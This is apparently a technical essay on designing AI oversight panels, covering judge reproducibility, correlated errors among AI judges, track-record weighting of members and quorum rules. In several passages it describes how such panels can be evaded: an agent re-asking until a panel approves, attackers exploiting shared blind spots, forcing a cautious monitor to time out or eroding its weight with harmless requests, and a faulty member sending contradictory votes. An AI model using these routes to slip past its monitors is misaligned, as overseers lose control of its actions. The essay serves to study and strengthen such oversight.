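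Discussion didn't make the committees agree much more either. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.575 before the authors replied and the reviewers conferred, and 0.586 afterwards. Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual opinion. They split about 6,000 scores from 2014 into the quality that reviewers agreed on, each reviewer's general severity, and their particular view of the paper. After they removed severity, the particular views accounted for half of the variation. In a simulation with that much subjectivity and three reviewers per paper, a second committee repeated about 63% of acceptances. The real figure was about 50%, with a standard error of eight percentage points, but the simulation left out discussion.

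If every paper had one right decision, the 23% disagreement would mean that the 2021 committees were wrong on at least 11.5% of papers on average. But research papers may not have one right decision, and they compete for places, which deletion requests do not. The relation between overall disagreement and how often a second panel repeats a rare verdict probably transfers better to AI oversight panels.

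### Swapping and dropping AI judges

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured the effect of changing the AI judges in a simulated crisis exercise. A player proposes an action and states its odds of success. A judge turns the proposal into a target number, and a 20-sided die roll decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine scripted games and kept them and the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the judge's ruling changed.

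Under the anchored method, a rule calculated a starting difficulty, which the judge could adjust. Under the free method, the judge set the difficulty itself. Epstein also had a panel of four models from different developers use the free method, and took the median. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Change | Anchored | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 judges the same actions again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
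| Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the same actions again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 as the only judge | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| The panel of four loses one member | not tested | 3.8% |

The first two rows show how often each judge disagrees with itself between runs. Two judges with identical standards would disagree with each other about as often. Epstein found that, under either method, replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than this noise did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. Most of the apparent effect of a new judge was inconsistency that the old judge already had. The anchored method reduced this noise far more than keeping the same model did.

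The last row covers 1,511 cases in which Epstein removed one member's ruling and took the median of the rest, which changed 3.8% of outcomes. Epstein warns that this figure is not directly comparable with the 7.9% for a lone judge, because removing one of four judges is a smaller change than replacing the only one. A fair test would swap one panel member for a fifth model, and Epstein did not run it. The panel's members also ruled freely, so the matching figure for a lone judge is 17.5% rather than 7.9%. Dropping a member reuses the rulings already made, so the 3.8% excludes run-to-run noise, which the figures for a swap include. A new member would bring its own standard and its own noise, so it would probably change more than 3.8% of outcomes.

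Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and the repeat runs took place six weeks after the originals, so some of the noise may come from updates to the models. The die roll also keeps some changes in a judge's ruling from affecting the outcome. If a judge moves the target from 9 to 12, the outcome changes only when the adjusted roll falls between them. Approval votes don't involve a die roll, so changes can't be hidden in this way.

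The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* is closer to an approval vote, since its three judges pass or fail individual assertions and the majority decides. It reports that when one judge was left out, the other two reached the full panel's verdict on 78% to 89% of assertions, depending on which judge was missing. On the rest, the two judges split, and the missing judge would have decided the verdict.

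For comparison, the researchers also ran the full panel three times on the same answers. The total score had a standard deviation of only 0.15 to 0.18 percentage points, which they take as a sign of stability, but individual verdicts can change even when the total barely does. If verdicts vary independently between runs, a verdict with probability P of being a pass adds P(1 − P) to the variance of the number of passes, and differs between two runs with probability 2P(1 − P). The expected number of changed verdicts is therefore twice that variance. With 5,414 assertions, a standard deviation of 0.15 points is about 8 assertions, so the variance is about 66 and around 130 verdicts would change between runs. At 0.18 points, about 190 would change. Rerunning the same panel would therefore change roughly 2.4% to 3.5% of verdicts, well below the effect of losing a judge.

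Epstein also directly observed changes in opposite directions largely cancelling out. The panel's outcomes differed from those of a fixed rulebook on 40 of the 378 actions, but 24 of these changed from failure to success and 16 from success to failure, so the number of successes rose by only eight. A company that checks its oversight panel by watching the approval rate would miss most of the changes that a new member brings, so it has to compare verdicts case by case.

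The panel also gave no useful warning of which rulings were fragile. The spread between its most and least generous members had a correlation of 0.02 with whether the outcome departed from the rulebook. Judges could signal that they were unsure by reporting a confidence below 0.4, but none did in 1,511 rulings. This doesn't contradict the arithmetic about contested cases, because a ruling can depart from the rulebook without being one that another panel would reverse. But it suggests that four AI judges may be too few, or too confident, to reveal which cases are contested.

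### How many votes a panel really has

When members tend to make the same mistakes, their votes carry less information than their number suggests. Suppose each of k votes has variance σ², and the average correlation between pairs of votes is r. The variance of their average is

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r]/k.

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number of votes*:

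m = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

If r, the average correlation between members' errors, is 0, all k votes count in full, and if it is 1, they count as one vote. For values in between, adding members can't raise the effective number of votes above 1/r, so a panel with an r of 0.5 never has more than two effective votes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model read pairs of sentences and decided, for each pair, whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main test used 1,000 pairs that 100 people had already labelled, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the majority label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine judges had 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. At the same correlation, five judges would have had 1.95 effective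 votes, and no number of judges could have had more than 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and its best member on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error patterns but voted independently, the panel was right about 94% of the time. All nine judges agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. With independent errors, about 0.02% of unanimous verdicts would have been wrong.

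Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and people disagreed about many of them, so it is debatable which verdicts were wrong. But Kohli got a similar result, 1.99 effective votes, on a test where judges picked the better of two answers and each question had a fixed right choice. Grouping the sentence pairs by how much people disagreed about them explained only a small part of the 22-point gap. The models are also no longer the newest, and later ones may share more or fewer errors.

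Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. Two models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, against an average of 0.39 for models from different developers. The three most similar pairs all combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike, and the effective number fell to 1.94.

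More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed little of the gap between the real panel and the simulated independent one. One method weighted each judge by its accuracy, learned from labelled examples, and another inferred each judge's pattern of errors from the votes alone. These closed at most 11% of the gap across four datasets. A third method, which set the weights according to the correlations between judges, closed 20.6% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a simple majority on another, so Kohli considers it unstable.

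### Why similar members make a panel steadier

Correlated errors damage accuracy, but they improve reproducibility. Suppose two judges answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong on a share e of them, and their errors have correlation r. Both are wrong on a share e² + re(1 − e), so they disagree on

2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

of the questions. With e = 0.3, replacing one judge with the other changes 42% of answers if their errors are independent, 26% if the correlation is 0.39, and 4% if it is 0.9. Each judge is still wrong on 30% of the questions in all three cases.

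Shared errors can make panels agree more often while making their verdicts less accurate. If five members are each wrong 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong on 16% of cases, and two such panels disagree on 27%. If all members of both panels are wrong on the same 30% of cases, the panels never disagree, but each is wrong almost twice as often as a panel with independent errors.

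When any one of its nine judges was removed, the accuracy of Kohli's panel stayed between 71.5% and 73.3%, and removing each of six judges raised it slightly. Individual verdicts could still have changed, because gains and losses in accuracy can cancel out. But the result shows that removing a member can leave a panel's accuracy almost unchanged because the others were already making the same judgements, right or wrong.

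Cortes and Lawrence argue that some inconsistency may even be desirable. If committees are bound to make mistakes, variation between them can stop one kind of paper from losing out every time. On an oversight panel, however, variation helps an agent that keeps asking, because a different panel may say yes. When panels share a mistake, an attacker who discovers it needs only one attempt, and changing the members will not stop the attack if the new ones make the same mistake.

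### Whether agreement shows that a verdict is right

Agreement among judges is some evidence that a verdict is correct. When at least one of Kohli's nine judges dissented, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% for unanimous verdicts. Sending split votes to a human first is therefore reasonable, but it can't catch errors that all members share.

Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, measured how common these errors are. They changed a number or a name in true statements to make them false, then asked three small open-weight models to accept or reject each one from memory. They also calculated how often all three would accept a false statement if each model kept its own error rate but erred independently. Among statements that a stronger model could recognise as false, all three accepted 15.9% of those with a wrong number, 3.13 times as many as independence predicts.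 They all accepted only 3.1% of those with a wrong name, but this was 18.13 times the prediction.

A majority vote accepted 42.7% of statements with a wrong number. Checking every split vote against trusted evidence lowered this to 20.1%, the share that all three models had accepted. For wrong names, the same policy lowered the rate from 11.9% to 3.5%. Raising the voting threshold could not lower these rates further, because a false statement that all three models accept passes any threshold.

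Giving the judges evidence worked better than scrutinizing split votes further. When the same three judges received a trusted reference for each statement, they no longer unanimously accepted any of these false statements. Using larger models instead did not have the same effect. Of 190 false scientific claims, the small models unanimously accepted 10 without references, and a panel of larger models accepted 21.

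The evidence has to be good, however. With references from a deliberately crude search tool, the panel still unanimously accepted at most two of the 190 false claims, but it accepted only about 30% of true claims, down from about 60%. References also did little about statements that contradicted themselves, apparently because a contradiction within a statement is a different problem from a conflict with the evidence. Judges with references accepted 42 of 300 such statements. Zhou and Lin studied short factual claims and weak judges, and they offer no guarantee for other settings. Still, their measurement is easy to copy. A panel's operator can submit requests known to be bad and compare the share approved unanimously with the product of the members' individual error rates.

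Such a test should include requests where something is missing. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges transcripts of medical consultations with pairs of notes that differed by one error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the flawed note lower than the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs, depending on the judge's design. When the error was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Voting and rewording the instructions did not make detection good enough to use. Listing the facts in the transcript and checking each one against the note helped, but the better of two such methods still found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

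Monitor C objects to the backup deletion because nobody has tested the newer backups. If the clinical result carries over, several other monitors might all overlook this omission unless the rubric tells them to look for a restore test.

It remains unclear what agreement means when the rubric leaves a case open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 AI judges marked the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All of them received the question, the official marking rules and a model answer. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Three leading AI judges reached 0.77, and the human examiners reached 0.36.

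Almost all of the difference came from three answers. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion but failed to cite the decisive section of the law, and the marking rules do not specify how serious this omission is. Examiner A treated the reasoning as unusable and gave 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave between 6 and 8. On the remaining 12 answers, the humans' agreement was 0.73 and the AI judges' was 0.79.

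Of the 26 AI judges, 22 marked the three disputed answers in or near the range of the two lenient examiners, and three fell between that range and examiner A's marks. Only one, a small model, came close to examiner A, and it gave one of the three answers 5.5. The lenient majority included models of every size and price, from every kind of supplier. The AI judges therefore agreed more than the human examiners because almost none of them shared examiner A's reading, although examiner A was qualified. Nobody can say which reading is right, so the study tests whether a panel covers the defensible readings more than whether it is correct. The study is also small, and the 95% interval for agreement among the human examiners runs from −0.09 to 0.71.

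Akarajaradwong and colleagues then formed all 20 possible panels of three from the human examiners and the three leading AI judges. Agreement was 0.49 or less on every panel with examiner A and 0.63 or more on every panel without A. By that measure, replacing A with any of the AI judges looks like an improvement.

Whether the replacement would change a verdict depends on how the panel combines its scores. If the pass mark is 5 and the panel takes the median, all 20 panels pass all three disputed answers, because A is always outvoted. If the panel takes the mean, the three human examiners pass the first disputed answer with 5.3, but examiner A and the Claude and GPT judges fail it with 4.0. The median verdict is fully reproducible, but it doesn't show that one examiner thought the answer nearly worthless.

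Companies often choose AI judges by how well they match a group of human reviewers, which makes the loss more likely. A judge that agreed with examiner A would score worse on that test than one that followed the majority, and would probably not be chosen. On the backup panel, monitor C is in the minority, as examiner A is. If its operator replaces it with the model that best matches the panel's past verdicts, the panel may well become more consistent but lose the only member that considers the restore test.

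## Weighting members by track record when they are often absent

The log-odds weights depend on how often each member is right, which nobody knows when a panel starts work. The panel can learn this from its record, but simple success rates mislead when members are often absent. If the human reviewer works only in the daytime, when requests are routine, a 95% success rate may mostly reflect easy cases. Monitor C might be right only 85% of the time because it also judges the difficult requests that arrive at night.

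The best-known solution comes from online learning, the study of how to make a series of predictions while learning from each result. A member that gives no prediction in a round is called a *sleeping expert*. Freund, Schapire and colleagues (1997) had text classification in mind in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*, with thousands of experts that each predict only when a particular word appears in an article. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025) applied the method to temperature forecasts. The same mathematics applies to an oversight panel as long as somebody eventually learns the right verdicts.

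### Learning the weights round by round

Applied to votes, each round of the method has four steps:

1. The panel adds up the weights of the present members on each side and issues the verdict with more weight behind it.
2. When the right answer arrives, the panel cuts the weight of every present member that was wrong, for example by half.
3. It multiplies the weights of all present members by a common factor, so that their total is the same as before the round.
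4. It leaves the weights of absent members alone.

Suppose monitor A, monitor C and the human reviewer start with 20 points each.

| | Monitor A | Monitor C | Human | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 20 | 20 | |
| Round 1 | approves | refuses | refuses | refuse (right) |
| New weights | 12 | 24 | 24 | |
| Round 2 | approves | refuses | absent | refuse (right) |
| New weights | 7.2 | 28.8 | 24 | |
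| Round 3 | absent | refuses | approves | refuse (wrong) |
| New weights | 7.2 | 19.8 | 33 | |

In round 1, A is wrong and drops to 10 points. The total is now 50, so the panel multiplies all three weights by 1.2 to restore it to 60. In round 2, A drops from 12 to 6, and the panel rescales only A and C, so their combined weight stays at 36. The human keeps 24. In round 3, C outweighs the human by 28.8 to 24 but is wrong, and the same procedure moves nine points from C to the human.

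Without the rescaling in step 3, members could gain influence by staying away. In round 2, the human's share would have risen from 40% to 44% even though the human judged nothing. Rescaling also solves the problem of easy cases. If all the present members are right, nobody's weight falls, and if they are all wrong, the rescaling cancels the cuts. Weights therefore change only when present members disagree, and each member's weight reflects how it did against its colleagues on the same cases.

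### What the method guarantees

The panel's loss in a round is the share of the weight held by the members present that voted the wrong way. A member's loss is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right. In the example, the panel's losses were 0.33, 0.33 and 0.55. The human attended rounds 1 and 3 and was right both times, for a total loss of 0, while the panel's losses in those rounds total 0.88.

The guarantee limits how large this gap can become. Let N be the number of members and Tₖ the number of rounds that member k attended. Let Pₖ be the panel's total loss over those rounds and Lₖ the member's own. If the panel chooses the size of its cuts well, then

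Pₖ − Lₖ ≤ √(Tₖ ln N / 2).

On a five-member panel, the limit for a member who attends 1,000 rounds is 28, or 2.8 percentage points per round. For a member who attends 100 rounds, it is 9 percentage points per round.

The proof follows the approach of Freund and colleagues, who track how a member's weight grows. Suppose the panel multiplies each present member's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is the *learning rate*, and then rescales. In every round that member k attends, its weight grows by a factor of at least e^(η(panel's loss − member's loss) − η²/8). But k started with 1/N of the total weight and can never hold more than all of it, so its weight can grow at most N-fold. Taking logarithms and adding up the rounds gives

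Pₖ − Lₖ ≤ (ln N)/η + ηTₖ/8,

and the best choice of η turns the right-hand side into the square root above. Halving a weight corresponds to η = 0.69. For 1,000 rounds, the best η is only 0.11, which cuts a mistaken member's weight by about 11%.

The best learning rate depends on how many rounds a member will attend, which nobody knows in advance. If the panel picks the rate that suits 1,000 rounds, the limit on its excess loss relative to a member who attends only 100 rises from 9.0 to 15.6. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, solved this by giving each member its own learning rate, which shrinks as differences between its losses and the panel's accumulate. Their method assigns an absent member the panel's own loss for the round, so the absence doesn't change its standing. The guarantee holds for every member at once, for any losses between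 0 and 1, and the limit still grows with √(Tₖ ln N), but with much larger constants. For five members who all attend 1,000 rounds, the formula allows an excess of up to 187, although the limit is lower when the member's losses stay close to the panel's.

If members report probabilities instead of votes, the panel can use *log loss*, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Freund and colleagues' theorem then limits the excess to ln N, about 1.6 for five members, regardless of the number of rounds. But log loss has no upper limit, so a member that gives the right answer a probability of zero has an infinite loss.

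These guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the cases, votes and absences, whereas the log-odds rule needs absences that are unrelated to the case. The panel's loss in each round is the share of present weight that voted wrongly. A verdict can be wrong whenever that share is at least half, so there can be up to twice as many wrong verdicts as the total loss. If the best of five members attends 1,000 rounds and errs in 100, the panel could issue as many as 256 wrong verdicts. The panel could avoid the doubling, on average, by picking one present member at random in proportion to weight and adopting its vote, but then the same votes could produce different verdicts.

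The comparison with monitor C also covers only the rounds that C attended. If an attacker makes C time out on every dangerous request, the panel can approve all of them without violating the guarantee relative to C.

### Comparing the panel with the best ordering of its members

Kleinberg, Niculescu-Mizil and Sharma (2010), in *Regret bounds for sleeping experts and bandits*, use a benchmark that covers every round. It is a panel that always follows the highest-ranked member present, using the fixed ranking of members that would have done best in hindsight. In the example, that ranking is the human first, then C, then A, and a panel following it makes no mistakes in the three rounds.

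To compete with the best ranking, the panel can treat each possible ranking as an expert that is never absent, and learn weights for the rankings. Five members have 120 possible rankings. Putting 120 in place of N in the earlier formula limits the excess to 49 over 1,000 rounds, while the limit against a single member is 28. The excess grows with √(T n log n) for n members and T rounds, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

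The difficulty is computing time, because the number of possible rankings grows from 3.6 million for ten members to about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that no fast method that draws a ranking without regard to who is present can overcome this difficulty unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Their proof considers rounds in which only two members are present and one of them is right. The best ranking then contradicts as few of these pairwise results as possible, and finding it is a well-known hard problem.

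That result did not rule out fast methods of another kind. *Adversarial Online Learning with Changing Action Sets* (Emamjomeh-Zadeh, Wei and colleagues, 2020) reports a later proof by Kanade and Steinke that covers these too. The proof shows that any fast method that matched the best ranking in the long run could also efficiently learn rules such as "(old and duplicated) or (temporary and unused)" from examples. Computer scientists have looked for an efficient way to learn such rules for decades without success.

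These results apply when an adversary picks both who is absent and who is right. If absences are random, *Sleeping Experts and Bandits with Stochastic Action Availability and Adversarial Rewards* (2009) gives a fast method whose excess grows with √(T log n). If an adversary picks the absences but each member has a fixed success rate, Kleinberg and colleagues show that the panel can follow the present member with the best average so far. With five members whose success rates are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%, their limit on the excess is 1,280 errors, however many rounds the panel sits. A fixed success rate is a strong assumption, though, because it rules out the problem of the daytime reviewer with easy cases.

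Emamjomeh-Zadeh and colleagues still assume an adversary but accept a weaker result. Their general method is fast, but it may make up to N times as many errors as the best ranking, plus a number that grows with N². For an oversight panel of five, keeping all 120 weights makes more sense. The hardness results matter mainly to a company that draws its panels from a pool of dozens of monitors and reviewers.

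### New members and outdated records

A monitor that joins in June can be treated as a member that was absent from January until then. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that the sleeping-experts setting therefore covers a growing set of experts. The operator still has to choose the newcomer's starting weight. If the newcomer starts with a share s of the total weight, ln(1/s) replaces ln N in the guarantee that compares the panel with the newcomer. This term is 1.6 for a share of 20% and 4.6 for a share of 1%, so a low starting weight worsens the panel's long-run performance only slightly.

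The difference is larger in the short run. Suppose a newcomer is right in several consecutive rounds in which all the other members are present and wrong. If the panel halves the weights of mistaken members, the newcomer gains a majority of the weight after three rounds if it starts with a 20% share, and after seven if it starts with 1%. With the 11% cut, it needs about 12 rounds from 20% and about 40 from 1%. The longer delay from a small starting weight may be acceptable on an oversight panel, because an untested monitor with 20% of the weight could tip a close vote on its first day. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) describes a version in which the operator chooses each newcomer's weight when it arrives, and the guarantee relative to that newcomer covers the rounds from its arrival onward.

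A new model can also inherit the weight its predecessor earned. Suppose monitor A has made 20 fewer mistakes than each of the other members, and its supplier then replaces the model under the same name. If each mistake halves a member's weight, A has about a million times the weight of any other member, and the new model would have to make 20 mistakes that the others avoid before its weight fell to their level.

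Methods for *shifting experts* deal with this by gradually forgetting old records. In a simple version, every member loses 1% of its weight after each round, and the panel divides the total lost equally among all members. On a panel of five, no member can then hold more than 99.2% of the weight, and monitor A would lose its majority after about seven mistakes. No member can fall below 0.2%, so one that improves can recover. If the panel applies the rule to absent members too, a member that has been away for months returns with a weight closer to the average. But the panel also discards good evidence when no member's performance has changed.

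Freund and colleagues avoid choosing the percentage. They imagine a separate expert for every combination of a member and a stretch of rounds, with each expert awake only during its stretch. They show that the panel needs to store only one weight per member. The extra log loss compared with the best sequence of k members grows roughly with k times the logarithm of the number of rounds. They acknowledge that an earlier method by Herbster and Warmuth has a slightly better limit on the extra loss, but it needs estimates of the number of rounds and the number of changes.

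### When nobody learns the right answer

An oversight panel often never finds out whether it was right. If it refuses to allow the deletion of the forty backup files, nobody learns whether deleting them would have done harm. If it approves, people will notice a mistake only when somebody needs one of the files.

One remedy is to investigate some cases thoroughly. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026) derives an upper bound on excess loss when the system gets feedback in m of T rounds. Ignoring other factors, the bound is proportional to T/√m, so investigating a quarter of the cases instead of all would roughly double it. The panel has to choose those cases itself, because learning only from approvals that went wrong would bias the results.

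Another option is to estimate the members' error rates from their votes alone, with a method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses it on the yes-or-no verdicts of AI judges. The method starts by treating the share of votes for approval in each case as the probability that approval is right. It then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

- For each member, it estimates how often the member approves when approval is right and how often when refusal is right. It uses only the cases that the member judged, and counts each case according to its current probability.
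- For each case, it updates the probability that approval is right by combining the votes cast as the log-odds rule does, but with separate weights for each member's approvals and refusals.

Each member's rates are estimated only from the cases it voted on, so missing votes need no special treatment as long as absences are unrelated to the case. The log-odds rule requires the same condition. If absences do depend on the case, the estimates describe a member's performance only on the kinds of case it attends.

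It may seem surprising that votes alone can reveal who is reliable. Take three members with success rates p₁, p₂ and p₃, who are equally accurate on good and bad requests and err independently. Let c₁₂ be twice the rate at which members 1 and 2 agree, minus one. Then c₁₂ = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1), and similarly for the other pairs, so

(2p₁ − 1)² = c₁₂c₁₃ / c₂₃.

If the members are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, members 1 and 2 agree on 74% of cases, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. These rates give c₁₂ = 0.48, c₁₃ = 0.32 and c₂₃ = 0.24, and the formula returns 90% for member 1. Agreement rates can't show whether a panel is usually right or usually wrong, because reversing every answer leaves them unchanged. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* resolves this by assuming that the majority is usually right.

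The formula also requires members to judge some of the same cases. If member 2 works only days and member 3 only nights, c₂₃ is unknown, which leaves three unknown success rates and only two equations. With few shared cases, the estimates are imprecise. If members 2 and 3 share 100 cases, an error of one standard error in either direction in their agreement rate moves the estimate for member 1 down to 84% or above 100%. With 2,500 shared cases, the range is 88% to 92%. An operator can create the overlap by sending a random sample of cases to every member, including those who were absent at the time.

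### What shared mistakes do to the estimates

The method of Dawid and Skene assumes that members' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Suppose member 1 is right 90% of the time, while members 2 and 3 are copies of one model that is right 70% of the time. The copies always agree with each other, and member 1 agrees with each of them in 66% of cases. The method therefore estimates that the copies are always right and that member 1 is right only 66% of the time. If the panel weighted votes by these estimates, the copies would always outvote member 1, its most accurate member.

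Real AI judges are not exact copies of each other, but the problem still appears in tests. On the main test in Kohli's study of nine judges, the method was right on 70.7% of the sentence pairs, while a simple majority was right on 72.0%. Every judge voted on every pair, so this result doesn't show how missing votes affect the method. To test that directly, one could delete some votes, first at random and then mostly on difficult pairs, and compare the estimated error rates with the true ones.

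*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes the shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. It argues that these create dense connections among all the judges, so sorting them into families would not capture the problem. It instead models the dependence between judges directly. More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. The highly accurate frontier models had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. At that correlation, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 1.8 independent votes.

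Some evidence suggests that members' reliability can be estimated without labels. *Who can we trust?* (2026) had AI judges compare pairs of texts and inferred each judge's reliability from the comparisons alone. These estimates correlated strongly with independent measures of the judges' evaluation ability, and using them gave better results than simple averaging. But a panel's votes alone don't show whether it resembles this case or the one with the two copies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses a small set of cases with trusted answers to choose between majority voting and more specialised methods. An oversight panel probably needs such a set too, even if it is too small to estimate every member's error rates.

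### When better weights change the verdict

Suppose that in the three-member example, A and C approve a request and the human refuses. Before round 1, approval wins by 40 points to 20. After round 3, the same votes produce a refusal by 33 points to 27. The same three members were present and voted the same way both times, so the verdict changed only because the weights were updated to reflect that the human was more reliable than first assumed.

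This is a loss of stability, and possibly of finality if the software recounts old votes with new weights. Storing the weights with each verdict prevents the recount and lets an auditor see why two identical sets of votes led to different results. It doesn't help the agent's operator, who has seen the panel approve a request in March and refuse the same one in April.

Learning can also unintentionally make the panel more lenient. Suppose monitor C refuses ten harmless deletions that the other four monitors approve. If each mistake halves a monitor's weight, C ends up with about a thousandth of the weight of each of the others, and its refusal to delete the only working backup then counts for almost nothing. An attacker could cause this deliberately by submitting harmless requests that C tends to refuse. The operator can reduce this danger by assigning a smaller loss to needless refusals than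 to harmful approvals. If a needless refusal has a loss of 0.05 and a harmful approval has a loss of 1, ten needless refusals reduce C's weight relative to the others by only 29%.

Smaller cuts make reversals rarer. If the three-member panel had cut weights by 11% instead of half, the weights after round 3 would be about 17, 21 and 22, and A and C could still outvote the human. But the panel would also react more slowly when a member got worse. Freezing the weights for a period confines changes to known dates, but the panel uses outdated weights in the meantime. New weights can make a panel more accurate only by reversing the result for some combination of votes.

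## Quorums: how many members must vote before a verdict counts

Every panel needs a quorum rule to keep a few members from deciding a case alone. Some panels also need one to keep two parts of a system from acting on opposite verdicts, which requires a larger quorum.

### When one recorder is enough

If one program collects the backup panel's votes, issues a single verdict on each request and never changes it, contradictory verdicts can't arise under any voting rule. In *Paxos Made Simple*, Lamport (2001) calls a single decision-maker the easiest design for a group of computers but an unsatisfactory one, because the group can make no further progress if it fails.

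Contradictions become possible when several gates act on the votes, or when the recorder can fail. A gate is a program that counts the votes and then carries out or blocks the action. A company with backups in two data centres might have a gate in each. For an example of the second case, suppose the recorder receives approvals from A, B and the human reviewer, sends the storage system the command to delete the files, and crashes before saving the result. A standby program takes over and collects the votes again, but the human has gone home. The standby counts two approvals and two refusals, so it writes "refused" in the audit log even though the files have already been deleted.

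Requiring a majority partly protects against conflicting verdicts. Any two majorities of the same panel share at least one member, so if each member votes only once on a case, approval and refusal can't both win. But as Lamport points out, losing one member can make it impossible to find out which side won. The standby can't tell whether the human cast a third approval, a third refusal or no vote. It has to wait for the human or run a protocol in which members record what they have already accepted.

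### Attendance quorums and approval quorums

An *attendance quorum* requires a minimum number of members to take part, while an *approval quorum* requires a minimum number of approvals. Suppose a panel has seven members, five must attend, and a majority of those present decides. If three members approve a request and one refuses, there is no verdict because only four have attended, and the action can't go ahead. If a fifth member then arrives and also refuses, the quorum is met and the request passes by three votes to two.

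A fixed number of approvals avoids this paradox. The table shows what happens as more opponents of the same request arrive.

| Votes for and against | Five must attend, majority of those present | Four approvals needed | Three approvals and a majority of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | No verdict | Not approved | Approved |
| 3 to 2 | Approved | Not approved | Approved |
| 3 to 3 | Not approved | Not approved | Not approved |
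| 3 to 4 | Not approved | Not approved | Not approved |

Only an attendance quorum lets an extra refusal help the request, so it violates the participation property from voting theory, even with only two possible verdicts.

Laruelle and Valenciano (2010), in *Majorities with a quorum*, combined the majority rules that parliaments use with four kinds of quorum. Of these, only the attendance quorum could give an opponent a reason to stay home instead of voting no. Many parliaments use an attendance quorum anyway. The British House of Commons requires 40 of its 650 members to take part, and the German Bundestag requires half. The Greek parliament has an approval quorum, so a bill needs the support of a majority of the members present and a quarter of all members.

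Opponents sometimes exploit the paradox. Italy's 2005 referendum on fertility treatment and embryo research needed half the electorate to vote for the result to count. Catholic bishops encouraged people to abstain, and only about a quarter voted. The proposals failed, although about 88% of those who voted wanted to lift the limits on research. Maniquet and Morelli (2013) show in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums* that staying away can also backfire, letting a proposal pass against the majority's wishes. Suppose three of the seven panel members support a request and four oppose it. If everyone attends, the panel refuses. If three opponents stay away, there is no verdict. But if only two stay away, the request passes by three votes to two.

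Timeouts can have the same effect even if AI monitors don't plan their absences. If each of these seven members is present 80% of the time, independently of the others, the attendance rule approves the request 7.9% of the time. Without a quorum, a majority of votes cast would approve it 10.3% of the time, so the attendance quorum prevents less than a quarter of these approvals. Requiring four approvals prevents all of them, because only three members support the request. But it also makes good requests fail more often. If four members support a request and three oppose it, the four-approval rule passes it only when all four supporters are present, which happens 41% of the time. The attendance rule passes it 56% of the time.

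A low approval quorum has a different weakness. If three approvals are enough, three lenient monitors can pass a request when nobody else answers. Requiring monitor C, which asks about restore tests, to attend every deletion case would be a poor fix because it would bring the paradox back. C could block a request by staying silent but not by refusing it. Requiring C's approval avoids the paradox but gives C a veto.

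Human reviewers may skip a vote because it takes time. In a model where voting takes effort, Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023), in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*, find that opponents may stay away under either kind of quorum, and that the two kinds often lead to the same outcome. The few experiments and election studies they review suggest that approval quorums discourage voting less than attendance quorums do, and perhaps not at all. Even if a missing refusal doesn't change the verdict, the panel loses the reviewer's reasons, so the operator should probably require reviewers on duty to answer every case.

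Members can also attend without taking a side. Suppose two of the seven members approve, one refuses, two answer that they are unsure and two don't answer. The request passes by two votes to one if the panel counts only votes for and against, but it fails if approval needs a majority of the five members present. Laruelle and Valenciano describe another rule that, as far as they know, no parliament has used. It leaves out unsure members but counts absent ones as opposed, so this request fails by three votes to two. Under this rule, an opponent gains nothing by staying away. However, one approval would be enough if the other six members were all unsure, so a panel would also need to require a minimum number of approvals.

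### Tolerating faulty members

If A and B approve deleting the backups while C and the human refuse, a faulty D can give both sides a majority by sending an approval to the storage system and a refusal to the audit log. The storage system then deletes the backups while the log records a refusal.

Larger quorums prevent this. Two quorums of q members from a panel of N have at least 2q − N members in common. If at most f members are faulty and

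2q − N > f,

then at least one of the shared members is not faulty. That member votes only once, so the two quorums can't have issued opposite verdicts.

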